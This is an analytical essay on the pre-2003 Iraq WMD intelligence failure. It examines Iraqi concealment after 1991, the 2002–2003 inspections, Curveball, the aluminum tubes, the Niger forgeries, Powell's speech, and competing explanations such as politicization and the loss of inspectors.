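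Vice President Dick Cheney drew a different lesson from Kamal's defection, that "we often learn more as a result of defections" than from inspections. *Sanctions with Inspectors* calls this a misreading. Kamal's defection revealed so much largely because Iraq, not knowing what he would say, gave the inspectors its hidden documents. Curveball was also a defector, but his account did not lead Iraq to release any documents, and nobody was inspecting Iraq when he gave it.

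### Orders that officials ignored

According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995. The records contain several reasons. Some officials kept valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, hidden in their gardens because they hoped to profit from them or were waiting for the regime to fall. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some of Saddam's most senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons.

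Saddam himself seems not to have been completely sure that Iraq had no active weapons programs. In several documents he and other leaders ask for confirmation of this. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they were worried that they could not control their scientists, though the questions could also be read as interest in having such programs. Her reading fits what happened after the inspectors left in 1998, when some scientists proposed new weapons work and were told not to go ahead because it would violate UN resolutions.

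By contrast, the Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a volume of its 2004 report, that Saddam so dominated the government that its strategic intent was "his alone." He wanted to end sanctions first and rebuild his weapons later, though he had no written plan. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Saddam could decide alone to invade Kuwait and still be unable to make a frightened engineer dig up a box buried in the garden. But an outsider who assumed that he controlled everything would have taken the box as evidence of government policy.

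Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered answering American and British accusations by publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers. Scientists and intelligence officers wrote to each other about why they couldn't. They said publication might break Iraq's obligations under nonproliferation treaties, expose its former foreign suppliers or reveal military details of its missiles. None of them objected that it would expose a current program. This is strong evidence that Iraq had none, because they were writing in private and would have had every reason to mention one.

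When inspectors were about to return, Iraqi officials were ordered never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas and wanted to avoid anything that someone could cite as a violation, but outsiders took such precautions as a sign that it was cleaning up evidence.

### Little to gain from honesty

The Security Council had linked the end of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament, but its members, some of whom had just fought a war against Iraq, would decide when Iraq had done enough. Saddam doubted early on that they would ever be satisfied. In a recorded meeting in August 1991 he said, "I have given them everything," listing his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and complained that he had not received even a piece of bread in return. He was apparently talking about the weapons he had ordered destroyed, but he had not given the inspectors all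 the information they wanted.

Saddam still kept trying for several years to get sanctions lifted. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years as a breach of its sovereignty. It hoped the Security Council would lift sanctions immediately, but the Council did not. After the defection in 1995 brought more suspicion instead of relief, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

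American officials gave Saddam grounds for this view. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow American policy. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, later said his biggest problem had been "selling cooperation to the Iraqis," because lifting sanctions would have been too politically damaging for American leaders.

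This explanation has the best evidence because much of that evidence comes from recordings that Saddam made for his own use and probably never expected Americans to hear. But it explains Iraq's behavior after 1995 better than its lies in 1991. The CIA's retrospective describes Iraqi leaders as optimistic at first that inspections and sanctions would both end quickly, and they lied then because they thought they could get away with it.

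Saddam also had reasons to keep inspectors away from particular buildings. After the defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its weapons, which took inspectors to military sites and Saddam's palaces. The security services that protected him had also carried out much of the secret destruction. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he had built many palaces partly so that attackers would not know which one he was in, and even the commander of the troops guarding them could not enter without written permission.

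The United States was meanwhile trying to bring about a coup. Geary (2024), a CIA historian reviewing Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap* (2024) for the agency's journal, writes that Saddam's circle saw inspections as part of the effort to remove him. Allegations in 1999 that Washington had used UNSCOM for spying suggest that this view had some basis. A dictator in his position would have shut inspectors out of his palaces whether or not he kept weapons there. CIA reviewers of the agency's Iraq analysis admitted that analysts had thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect.

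### Was Saddam bluffing?

After the war, many people settled on another explanation, that Saddam had deliberately left the world unsure whether he had weapons to frighten Iran. The Iraq Survey Group set out the official version of this view. Saddam regarded Iran as his main enemy and believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the war of the 1980s. He had also used them at home, bombing Shia rebels with the nerve agent sarin in March 1991. In his view, the survey group wrote, the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion about Iraq's weapons "gave pause to Iran." He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist that disables a strong arm, because they would show his enemies where he was weak.

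The direct evidence that Saddam had a policy of bluffing is thin. The survey group acknowledged that he never discussed deception as a policy. Its source for this, and for the claim that he was privately deceiving the world, was his cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali." Elsewhere in the same volume, the group uses al-Majid as its example of an uncooperative prisoner, who talked colorfully and at length but never provided substantial information. A former minister said that Saddam's ego kept him from admitting he had no weapons, but also that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing.

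The survey group also found that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders thought the immediate risk from Iran was low. Iraq officially maintained throughout that it had no banned weapons. In August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM declare it disarmed, which would have been odd for a government that depended on people believing it still had them.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds "no new evidence" for the bluff in the Iraqi records. That absence is some evidence against the bluff, because Saddam's government recorded its meetings almost obsessively. Coll had access to about 2,000 hours of recordings, according to Geary. In January 1991, Saddam was recorded discussing which cities he wanted to attack with chemical and germ warheads. Since he was willing to say that while being recorded, he would probably have mentioned a plan to fool the Iranians at some point over the next twelve years. But he was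 secretive even with his closest aides, and the surviving recordings are incomplete, so their silence about a bluff is not conclusive.

The idea that Iraq was bluffing also predated the investigation that seemed to confirm it. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq was no longer a threat to the region, and that it might be behaving as it did because it feared looking weak to Iran. Braut-Hegghammer points out that people who had made this judgment in 1992 were involved again after 2003, and suspects that their earlier view influenced their conclusions.

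In a passage of his history reproduced on Goodreads, Coll writes that Saddam assumed the CIA knew he had no weapons, and so took the accusations as propaganda for a plan to get rid of him. On this account, he saw little point in proving his innocence to people he thought already knew it. Stars and Stripes (2024) describes Coll's Saddam as expecting the CIA to see through his bluff, so the book complicates the idea that he was bluffing without entirely rejecting it.

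Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, still defends a version of it. He told CBS News in 2023 that Saddam had kept his disarmament secret from Iran but expected the CIA to discover it and the United States then to lift sanctions. The expectation about sanctions is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which Saddam and his advisers come to doubt that anything they do will end them.

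Coll's account is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's rule of admitting only what outsiders already knew. If Saddam thought the CIA knew everything, his officials had no reason to panic when Kamal fled. Saddam may have believed that American spies knew the weapons were gone, but not that they knew every old secret about how Iraq had made or tested them. That would explain why he saw the accusations as insincere but still kept his files secret.

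Fear of punishment and hostility to inspectors probably explain most of what Saddam's government did, and the records support both much better than they support a bluff aimed at Iran. Saddam may still have been glad that the Iranians were unsure about his weapons.

### Why honest disclosure looked like cheating

The title of *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) refers to Iraq's choice about how much to reveal when further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial also prevented it. Officials who could not agree, or could not make their subordinates obey, made the problem worse. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the idea but argues that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the United States also failed to offer a believable reward for honesty. This correction is fair, but a better US offer would not have restored the records that Iraq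 destroyed in 1991.

The dilemma can arise even when analysts are competent and unbiased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 80 percent sure Iraq has hidden weapons before it declares that it has none. If they think Iraq is half as likely to say this when it has weapons as when it doesn't, the declaration lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, which leaves them 67 percent sure.

Now suppose Iraq decides to be honest and hands over a cache of old documents, which prove that it made the same declaration for years while it was lying. The analysts learn that Iraq would deny having weapons whether or not it had them, so they disregard the denial and go back to 80 percent. They are reasonably more suspicious than before, even though Iraq has told the truth and the documents concern only the past.

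Iraq had been caught lying, which gave others a reason to discount its earlier statements. It also had trouble convincing them that it had changed, because it opened its files only after Kamal had fled. A government that was still hiding weapons might have done the same, giving up the secrets that a defector was about to expose and keeping the rest.

But by the same calculation, analysts who stop believing Iraq's denials should go back to 80 percent and no higher. The CIA's reviewers described how easily analysts forget this when they wrote that a party's record as "an effective deceiver" becomes "a heavy factor" in an analyst's calculations. Iraq's long record of lying gave the agencies a fair reason to disbelieve its denials in 2002, but they also wrongly treated that record as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons at the time.

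## Why did the inspectors' return not correct the estimates?

From November 27, 2002, inspectors could enter the buildings where American agencies suspected Iraq of working on banned weapons. By mid-March they had found no such work and had refuted some of the agencies' evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that many analysts did not think this was significant.

### What the inspectors found

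UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors came unannounced, and Iraq nearly always let them in promptly. By the end of February they had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples and screened three-quarters of them, and the results matched Iraq's declarations, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

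The inspectors did establish one violation. In December Iraq declared two new missiles that had exceeded the permitted 150 kilometers in some tests, though it argued that the Al Samoud 2 was legal. A panel of international experts disagreed, and on February 21 UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2. By March 7 Iraq had destroyed 34 of them. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," UNMOVIC's head told the Security Council (Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). The agencies had been right about the missiles, but the inspectors needed little investigation to find them because Iraq had declared them.

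The other finds were small, and included some empty chemical munitions, a liter of an ingredient for mustard gas, and pre-1991 papers on uranium enrichment found in a scientist's home. Inspectors looking for mobile biological factories found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar at several places and found no underground weapons plants. The IAEA visited buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998, and saw no sign of nuclear work in any of them. It also found that Iraqi industry had decayed, and that fewer than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked at the company that succeeded their group.

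### A vaccine institute and 13,000 rockets

The National Intelligence Estimate had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a place where Iraq could make biological agents. Satellites had shown construction and increased activity there, and Curveball had linked it to the mobile factories he had described. Inspectors visited the institute and found no evidence of weapons work. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

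CIA officials said that UNMOVIC had recruited from more countries than UNSCOM and that its new inspectors had a lot to learn. This was a fair reason to give their findings less weight, but even a novice inside the building at Amiriyah could see more than an analyst could from overhead images. The evidence against Amiriyah was also poor to begin with. Analysts later agreed that the activity there could have been ordinary public health work, and Iraq had been running huge vaccination campaigns in those years. A CIA biological analyst knew of no attempt to estimate how much the campaigns would have increased activity at a vaccine institute.

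The IAEA had assembled a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts, so inexperience could not explain its findings on the aluminum tubes. At the factory that Iraq said the tubes were for, inspectors saw workers making propellant and warheads and painting rockets. The inspectors counted 13,000 finished rockets, made from older tubes of the same alloy. Many of the unused older tubes had corroded outdoors. Iraq said that it would run out of usable tubes within 12 to 18 months, and that it wanted a protective coating on the new tubes to keep them from corroding too.

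CIA analysts had thought the tubes' fine tolerances were suspicious. Iraq gave the IAEA design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes that explained them. Engineers had set the first tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and their copies had worked badly. The project then stalled repeatedly, and the specifications changed each time a committee reviewed it. On March 7 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges (IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

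The CIA rejected the IAEA's conclusions in reports that gave few details of what the IAEA had found and suggested that Iraq was fooling it. Most of the intelligence agencies' replies went only to senior policymakers. The CIA could have argued that Iraq had a real rocket program but still wanted the new tubes for centrifuges, but then Iraq would have had to fake years of muddled committee work. The CIA also paid contractors to test some of the tubes by spinning them, but did not consult the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. A CIA analyst explained that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

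### The letters from Niger

The October estimate also contained a claim that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium ore and yellowcake, a processed form of it. A foreign intelligence service had reported a possible deal with Niger for up to 500 tons. Even a real deal would have been weak evidence of a bomb program, because Iraq already had about 550 tons of uranium in storage that the IAEA checked every year. On October 6 the CIA told the White House that the evidence for the claim was weak, and the White House cut the claim from a speech by President Bush.

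Three days later an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of letters that seemed to document the deal. The journalist's source wanted 15,000 euros for them. INR's nuclear analyst was suspicious at once. One of the accompanying papers, with the same stamp as the uranium document, described Iraq and Iran as allies in a military campaign against the major world powers. INR offered copies to the other agencies on October 16, and the CIA's set ended up in a vault. The CIA's analysts did not ask for the letters, because they thought they had already seen the text in the foreign service's reports and did not need it for their nuclear case.

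Bush still used the claim in his State of the Union address on January 28, attributing it to the British government. On December 17, American officers had checked a report that uranium from Niger was in a warehouse in Benin. They saw what appeared to be bales of cotton, but their service did not publish this until February 10. Nobody contacted the businessman named in the report, and CIA officials told the committee that "no one even thought to do that."

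Kelley says that the IAEA waited months for the letters, then needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. Inspectors compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. Some of the names and titles did not match the people who had held those offices, according to Democracy Now!, which quoted an American official as saying, "We fell for it." The IAEA pointed out in April that forged letters did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium, and the British government said it had other information. Both points were fair, but the letters could no longer count as evidence.

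### What could Iraq have declared?

When Iraq submitted its declaration on December 7, UNMOVIC found that the biological part was essentially a reorganized version of one from 1997 and the chemical part was based on one from 1996. Blix was disappointed that the declaration contained no new documentary evidence, since he thought a government with such a developed bureaucracy should have had more documents.

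CIA analysts reviewed the declaration within ten days and criticized its nuclear section for failing to explain Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes or acknowledge that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The review went to the president as "U.S. analysis," although INR and the Energy Department, which disagreed with the CIA about the tubes, had no chance to comment on the draft. An Energy Department analyst wrote in an email that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

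It was reasonable to ask Iraq to explain the tubes. But if Iraq had not tried to buy uranium from Niger, it could answer the criticism that its declaration omitted such an attempt only by making a false confession. Iraq would have left the uranium out whether it was telling the truth or hiding an attempt, so the omission was not evidence of lying.

The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq in 1991. In November 2002 it gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, which made a failure to prove disarmament much more dangerous for Iraq. American officials then treated this failure as evidence that the weapons existed. Even INR, the most skeptical of the agencies, suggested that Secretary of State Colin Powell ask why anyone should trust Iraq about recent activity when it was still lying about the old issues. Blix was more careful, saying that Iraq had to provide either credible accounts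 of the missing items "or the proscribed items, if they exist."

Iraq found it very hard to provide such accounts. In February and March it dug up the site where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs in 1991, and recovered eight complete bombs and many fragments. It also proposed measuring traces of the anthrax it had dumped. Blix replied that the results would be open to interpretation, and that Iraq would still have to show how much anthrax it had made. At the end of May UNMOVIC reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the list of unresolved issues, which could stay the same length even if inspectors searched hundreds of sites and found no weapons.

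### Powell's speech

On February 5 Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. He had asked for solid intelligence. INR had marked 38 items in a draft of the speech as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters had removed or corrected 28 of them.

Some of the remaining claims gave reasons why inspectors would find nothing. Powell showed a satellite image of trucks at Amiriyah on November 25, two days before inspections resumed, and said this was something "we almost never see at this facility." If Iraq had driven the evidence away, inspectors should expect to find a clean building. But an imagery analyst who had compared the picture with earlier ones thought the traffic was routine, and several colleagues agreed. Another analyst, responsible for watching the site, still thought it unusual. Their agency had no way to get an independent review, and nobody outside it heard about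 the disagreement.

Powell also said that "sources" had described a missile brigade hiding biological warheads in palm groves. The committee received only one report of this, and INR had twice objected to the claim. The draft also claimed that Iraqi intelligence officers were posing as weapons scientists in interviews. INR answered that the inspectors were often leading specialists who would ask about subjects such as nuclear physics and microbiology. Kelley recalls that Bush made a similar claim in the State of the Union address, and that the inspectors had known some of the scientists in question since the 1990s. Anyone who believed the scientists were impostors could dismiss whatever they said.

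Powell cited four human sources for the mobile factories. The main one was Curveball, and another was an exile whose information the DIA had declared partly fabricated in a notice. A defense intelligence official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not realize that the exile was one of Powell's sources. When the specialist who had met Curveball objected the day before the speech, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say." The manager told the committee that he had based this on newspaper reports and was trying to calm a friend.

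### Did Washington hold back its best sites?

On February 11 Tenet told senators that the United States had given inspectors information on every site of high or moderate value. The committee found this incorrect. The agencies had listed 148 top sites and rated 37 of them high priority. They volunteered detailed files on 20 of these 37 and answered UN requests about six. They said they had exchanged information on another seven in discussions, many of which took place before UNMOVIC existed. They shared nothing on the last four.

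The first files reached the inspectors on December 31, more than a month after inspections began. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) also describes the information from governments as limited, though it increased toward the end.

There is less evidence that Washington hid its best leads. The CIA said it left out many sites because it had nothing new to offer on them or because inspectors already knew them well. It left out a graveyard because it thought inspectors would not want to dig up bodies. In February UNMOVIC's head of intelligence asked the Americans to stop sending files because his inspectors could not keep up. UN officials later told the committee that the American leads had run out, although other countries' leads had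 not all been followed up when inspections stopped.

The agencies had shared some information on 33 of the 37 sites where they thought inspectors were most likely to find something, so the inspectors' failure to find weapons should have worried them. That failure would have meant less if the agencies had kept back their best information. Before the inspections, they could have written down what they expected at each site and how far they would lower their estimate if it was not there.

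Inspectors could test some of the claims more easily than others. A nuclear program needs uranium, large equipment and specialists, and the IAEA could look for each of them. A few trucks making biological agents could keep moving, so inspectors could not have ruled them out in four months. That was a reason to be less confident that the trucks existed, especially when the claim rested on Curveball.

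### The case for doubting the inspectors

Iraq had deceived inspectors on a large scale before. Before 1991 it ran a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA inspected the nuclear material it declared, and until 1995 it hid much of its biological program from UNSCOM. Squassoni (2003) wrote in *Iraq*, a March 2003 report for the Congressional Research Service, that many people expected little of the new inspections because of this record. The CIA also had circumstantial evidence that Iraq got advance warning of some visits, although UNMOVIC had seen no convincing sign of this.

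Blix did not declare Iraq disarmed either. In February he told the Council that "we do not know every cave and corner" of Iraq, according to UNMOVIC's text of the briefing. By March 7 his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on UNMOVIC's terms. He welcomed Iraq's recent initiatives but said that, coming after three or four months, they could not count as the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded. He also thought Iraq was giving inspectors access mainly because of outside pressure. American and British forces were then preparing to invade.

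These were good reasons not to treat a few months of clean inspections as proof. But the earlier failures happened under different conditions. Before 1991 the IAEA had mainly checked what Iraq declared, while in 2003 inspectors could go anywhere without notice. UNSCOM had found strong evidence of the biological program before Hussein Kamal defected. Iraq let inspectors in because of the threat of force, and it was unclear what would happen once the troops went home, but that does not make what the inspectors saw in the buildings less reliable.

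Kelley says that by early 2003 the IAEA's inspectors were highly confident that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort of any kind. Officially, the IAEA was more cautious. It reported in April that it had found no evidence of a revived program, but that it would have needed another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance, and that some uncertainty would have remained even then. The intelligence agencies therefore had good grounds by March to abandon their judgment that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, or at least to hold it with much less confidence. They had weaker grounds to stop believing that Iraq had kept some old chemical or biological weapons, because small stocks are easier to hide. But the inspectors' results should also have made them doubt that Iraq was producing such weapons on the scale they had described in October.

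## Was the loss of inspectors the cause, or was it politics and fear?

By March 2003 inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than three months, but neither the American nor the British agencies had seriously reconsidered their estimates. Losing the inspectors in 1998 may explain the agencies' original mistakes, but it can't explain why they didn't correct them once inspectors were reporting again. Critics have blamed pressure from politicians who wanted a war, embarrassment at having underestimated Iraq before 1991, and fear after September 11, 2001.

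There is still a good case that the loss of inspectors was the main cause. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who mostly blames politicians, accepts part of this case in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011). He writes that without inspectors, analysts mostly had to estimate what Iraq could do from what they assumed it wanted to do.

Richard Kerr, the former CIA deputy director who led the agency's internal review, said in a January 2006 PBS interview (*Richard Kerr*) that analysts kept adding new fragments to the long run of information from the inspection years. They never asked whether the reports from the last few years would convince anyone on their own, and Kerr thinks they would not have. He had seen some of the material in the summer of 2002, when the CIA asked a group of outsiders to look at it, and had found it too thin to support high confidence. He also faults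 analysts for never directly asking whether Iraq could have sustained such large programs through ten years of sanctions.

### Why 2002?

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, raised the best objection to this account. *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) argued that American assessments expressed fairly low concern from 1998 to 2001 and dramatically more in 2002. A year later the Senate committee blamed the failure on weak analysis and poor collection. *A Job Half Done* (Cirincione and Orton, 2004) replied that if those were the only causes, the assessments should have begun to diverge from reality as soon as inspections ended. The sharp rise came only after the agencies had been without inspectors for more than three years.

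The classified estimates had started to change before September 11. The table shows the main changes relative to that date and to June 2002, when Vice President Cheney began making regular visits to CIA headquarters. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, finds no sign that the administration tried to manipulate intelligence before that summer.

| Change | Date | After September 11? | After the visits began? |
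|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies judge that Iraq is reviving its biological program | August 1999 | No | No |
| Curveball's reports raise the biological estimate further | December 2000 | No | No |
| CIA judges that the aluminum tubes are for centrifuges | April 2001 | No | No |
| Satellite analysts notice the truck at al Musayyib | Spring 2002 | Yes | No |
| Agencies raise the chemical stockpile to as much as 500 tons | October 2002 | Yes | Yes |
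| Most agencies judge that Iraq has restarted its nuclear program | October 2002 | Yes | Yes |

The objection therefore seems about half right. The biological estimate and the CIA's view of the tubes had changed before anyone in the White House was pressing for a case against Iraq. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) acknowledged that the agencies had probably overestimated Iraq's chemical and biological weapons before 2002 too, perhaps by assuming that production would keep growing despite sanctions. But the larger estimate of the chemical stockpile, the joint nuclear judgment and the flat statement that Iraq "has" weapons all date from the autumn of 2002 and still need explaining.

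Jervis points out that the chemical and nuclear estimates changed when new information arrived. The information was bad, but analysts believed it, so *The Intelligence Bell Curve* goes too far in saying that the change in 2002 apparently owed nothing to new evidence. The loss of access helps explain why a few weak reports moved the estimates so far, because nobody could go and check them.

### What counts as pressure?

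The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure analysts" into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. All its members approved the report, but the Democrats disputed this finding. John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat, thought the committee had defined pressure too narrowly, according to PBS (2004). He thought analysts were under pressure simply because the government's most senior officials had already announced the answer. The Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said there was no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst.

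The Los Angeles Times article *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that many analysts did describe pressure, but over possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where officials repeatedly had them reread old reports. None said the pressure had changed a conclusion. A deputy director of the CIA's terrorism analysis office described feeling pressure "to ensure we got this one right."

Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a poor way to find out. Jervis quotes a committee interviewer telling Richard Kerr that the staff couldn't find any of the people who had supposedly felt pressured. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr answered. The White House also refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the staff could not check how analysts had written for their most important reader.

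The WMD Commission used a broader definition of politicization, which included unprofessional manipulation by intelligence officers themselves, and still found none. The website for Douglas Feith's book War and Decision quotes this finding. Feith is not neutral, since he ran the Pentagon office whose staff criticized the CIA for failing to connect Iraq with al-Qaeda, but the finding is the commission's own.

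Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thinks the inquiries asked the wrong question. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a 2006 discussion, he says that politicization almost never involves coercing analysts. Policymakers' questions steer analysts toward some subjects and away from others. Drafts that suit the policy get through review more easily, because managers would rather not send policymakers unwelcome assessments.

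Roberts answered that Pillar had said nothing of the kind when the committee interviewed him, according to the Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006). *Politicizing intelligence?*, a commentary in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that Pillar had really described agencies politicizing themselves. That objection is more about blame than causes, because a manager who tones down a paper he expects the vice president to dislike is responding to politics, even if nobody has pressured him directly. But Pillar's claim is hard to test, because a manager who sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons would have passed the same papers.

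Pillar was also asked what the agencies would have concluded without all this. On weapons, he suspected there would have been no "fundamental differences in the judgments," only in wording, caveats and emphasis. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) welcomed his article on the subject as confirmation of its own study. The article did support the charge of politicization, but his answer suggests that politics explains the tone of the weapons estimates much better than their substance.

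### How much could pressure do?

Rovner has the most developed theory of when politicians pressure intelligence agencies. He thinks they do it when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and face a group strong enough to defeat it. Otherwise they can ignore intelligence they dislike, as he says the Bush administration mostly did until mid-2002.

Rovner tests the theory by comparing the United States with Britain. American intelligence agencies keep some distance from policymakers, while government departments have seats on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. If closeness to policymakers explained politicization, the British assessments should have been politicized and the American ones should not. Rovner finds politicization in both countries, and finds that it grew worse when leaders needed help persuading doubters at home.

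His clearest examples of direct pressure come too late to explain the National Intelligence Estimate. In October 2002, after the estimate was finished, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice called Tenet and urged him to "clarify the issue" with reporters who had noticed differences between the agencies and the president. On December 21, Bush complained that a CIA briefing on the weapons would not persuade the public, and Tenet reportedly told him the case was a "slam dunk." Tenet later said he had meant only that the public case could be strengthened, and he agreed to declassify material to make it more dramatic.

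As evidence of political pressure in the months before the estimate, Rovner cites Cheney's visits, the administration's confident public statements, and a difference between the CIA's internal and external papers. He says analysts' internal papers stayed ambiguous while papers for policymakers grew firmer. One of his examples is a paper of August 1, 2002, in which the CIA confidently told senior officials that the tubes were for enriching uranium, although it had gathered no additional evidence. But the CIA had been saying this since April 2001, so the paper is weak evidence that pressure changed the agency's view.

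The question of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda is a useful comparison, because the political pressure was heavier there and analysts had no strong belief for it to reinforce. Jervis stresses that the agencies never concluded that the two were allied, although the administration wanted them to. Rovner points out that they did move somewhat toward the administration's position. In June 2002 the CIA issued a paper on the subject whose preface described its approach as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections," and the agency's regional analysts complained that the paper was one-sided.

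Both are right. Together they suggest that political pressure could slant a paper but could not produce a conclusion that analysts disbelieved. On weapons, the administration did not need to force a conclusion, because analysts already believed most of what it wanted to hear. The military's measures to protect its troops from chemical and biological attack suggest that the belief was real, as does the analysts' astonishment when searchers found nothing.

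Critics often cite a British record from July 2002, in which Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, reported from Washington that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy." Jervis argues that Dearlove meant the alleged links to al-Qaeda. British and American agencies agreed almost completely about weapons, so Dearlove would hardly have accused the Americans of faking a conclusion his own service shared.

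### The lessons of 1991 and September 11

Jervis thinks the American agencies overcorrected for their failure before 1991, much as Butler thought the British had. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld also criticized the American agencies for assuming that countries building missiles could not adapt products ostensibly bought for other purposes. Jervis thinks this criticism made them more willing, three years later, to believe that Iraq would rework unsuitable tubes into centrifuges.

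This explains the direction of the error better than its timing. Analysts remembered 1991 just as well in 1999 and 2000, when they reported no sign of a revived nuclear program.

Fear after September 11 fits the timing better. Rumsfeld told Congress in July 2003 that the coalition had acted without dramatic new evidence about Iraq's weapons, having seen the existing evidence in a new light, "through the prism of our experience of 9/11." But he was explaining why governments went to war, and a government can stop tolerating a risk even if the risk hasn't grown. Fear may have contributed to some estimates that rose in late 2001, including one that gave even odds that Iraq's biological program included smallpox. It can't have contributed to Curveball's reception, the CIA's first paper on the tubes, or the firmer British assessment of May 2001, which all came before the attacks.

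### What did other countries' services believe?

Jervis writes that every intelligence service seems to have thought Iraq had active weapons programs, including the services of countries that opposed the war, though these were perhaps less confident. The governments of those countries were not asking for a case for invasion, so the basic mistake did not require pressure from Washington or London.

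The agreement is weaker evidence that the belief was well founded, because the intelligence services were not independent of one another. They relied on UNSCOM's list of unresolved items, remembered the same Iraqi lies, and shared sources. Reports from Curveball, a German source, shaped the American and British estimates.

Cirincione and Orton dispute the common excuse that everyone, including the United Nations, got it wrong. UN inspectors, who had just been inside the buildings, were more careful than people who hadn't. They never said that Iraq had the weapons, only that it might have some components or materials. A month before the war, Blix warned the Security Council that nobody should "jump to the conclusion that they exist."

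Reports from Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited, show how much interpretation depended on the reader. According to FPRI, he reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological factories and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. Jervis writes that accounts disagree about what Sabri said and how much he knew, and that senior American officials took his reports as powerful confirmation that the weapons existed. They kept the reports from working analysts, who might have noticed details that contradicted this reading.

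### Why did INR come out differently?

INR's dissent on the nuclear program is a problem for each of these explanations. INR had lost the same inspectors, remembered the same surprise in 1991 and lived through the same September 11. It was also part of the State Department, and so closer to policymakers than the CIA. None of these conditions forced an agency to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Jervis notes one possible reply, that Secretary of State Powell was powerful enough to shield his analysts while the CIA took most of the pressure.

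He thinks the agencies differed mainly in what they found plausible. INR's analysts rejected the Niger report largely because they doubted that Iraq would attempt a deal in which it was "bound to be caught," not because they had read the evidence more carefully than everyone else.

That can't be all of it, because INR made the same mistake as everyone else on chemical and biological weapons. On the nuclear question, inspectors had settled more before they left, so analysts had less missing material to worry about. The Energy Department's experts had also offered a specific innocent explanation for the main piece of evidence, the tubes, while nobody had done the same for the gaps in Iraq's chemical accounts. INR's dissent suggests that analysts without access could still resist the general expectation when someone gave them a concrete alternative.

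Chance mattered too. Jervis observes that the nuclear estimate depended heavily on one CIA analyst, who had worked in the enrichment industry and decided almost at once that the tubes were for centrifuges. Jervis suggests that the agencies might have ended up close to INR's position if someone else had held that job. Without Curveball, they would have had little to say about the size of any biological program.

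### Was it a reasonable mistake?

Jervis's own explanation is that the conclusion was very plausible. Iraq had sought and used such weapons before, still had the money and the scientists, and was obstructing inspectors even though this did it great harm. The truth would have sounded absurd in 2002. For instance, some of Saddam's scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid he would find out.

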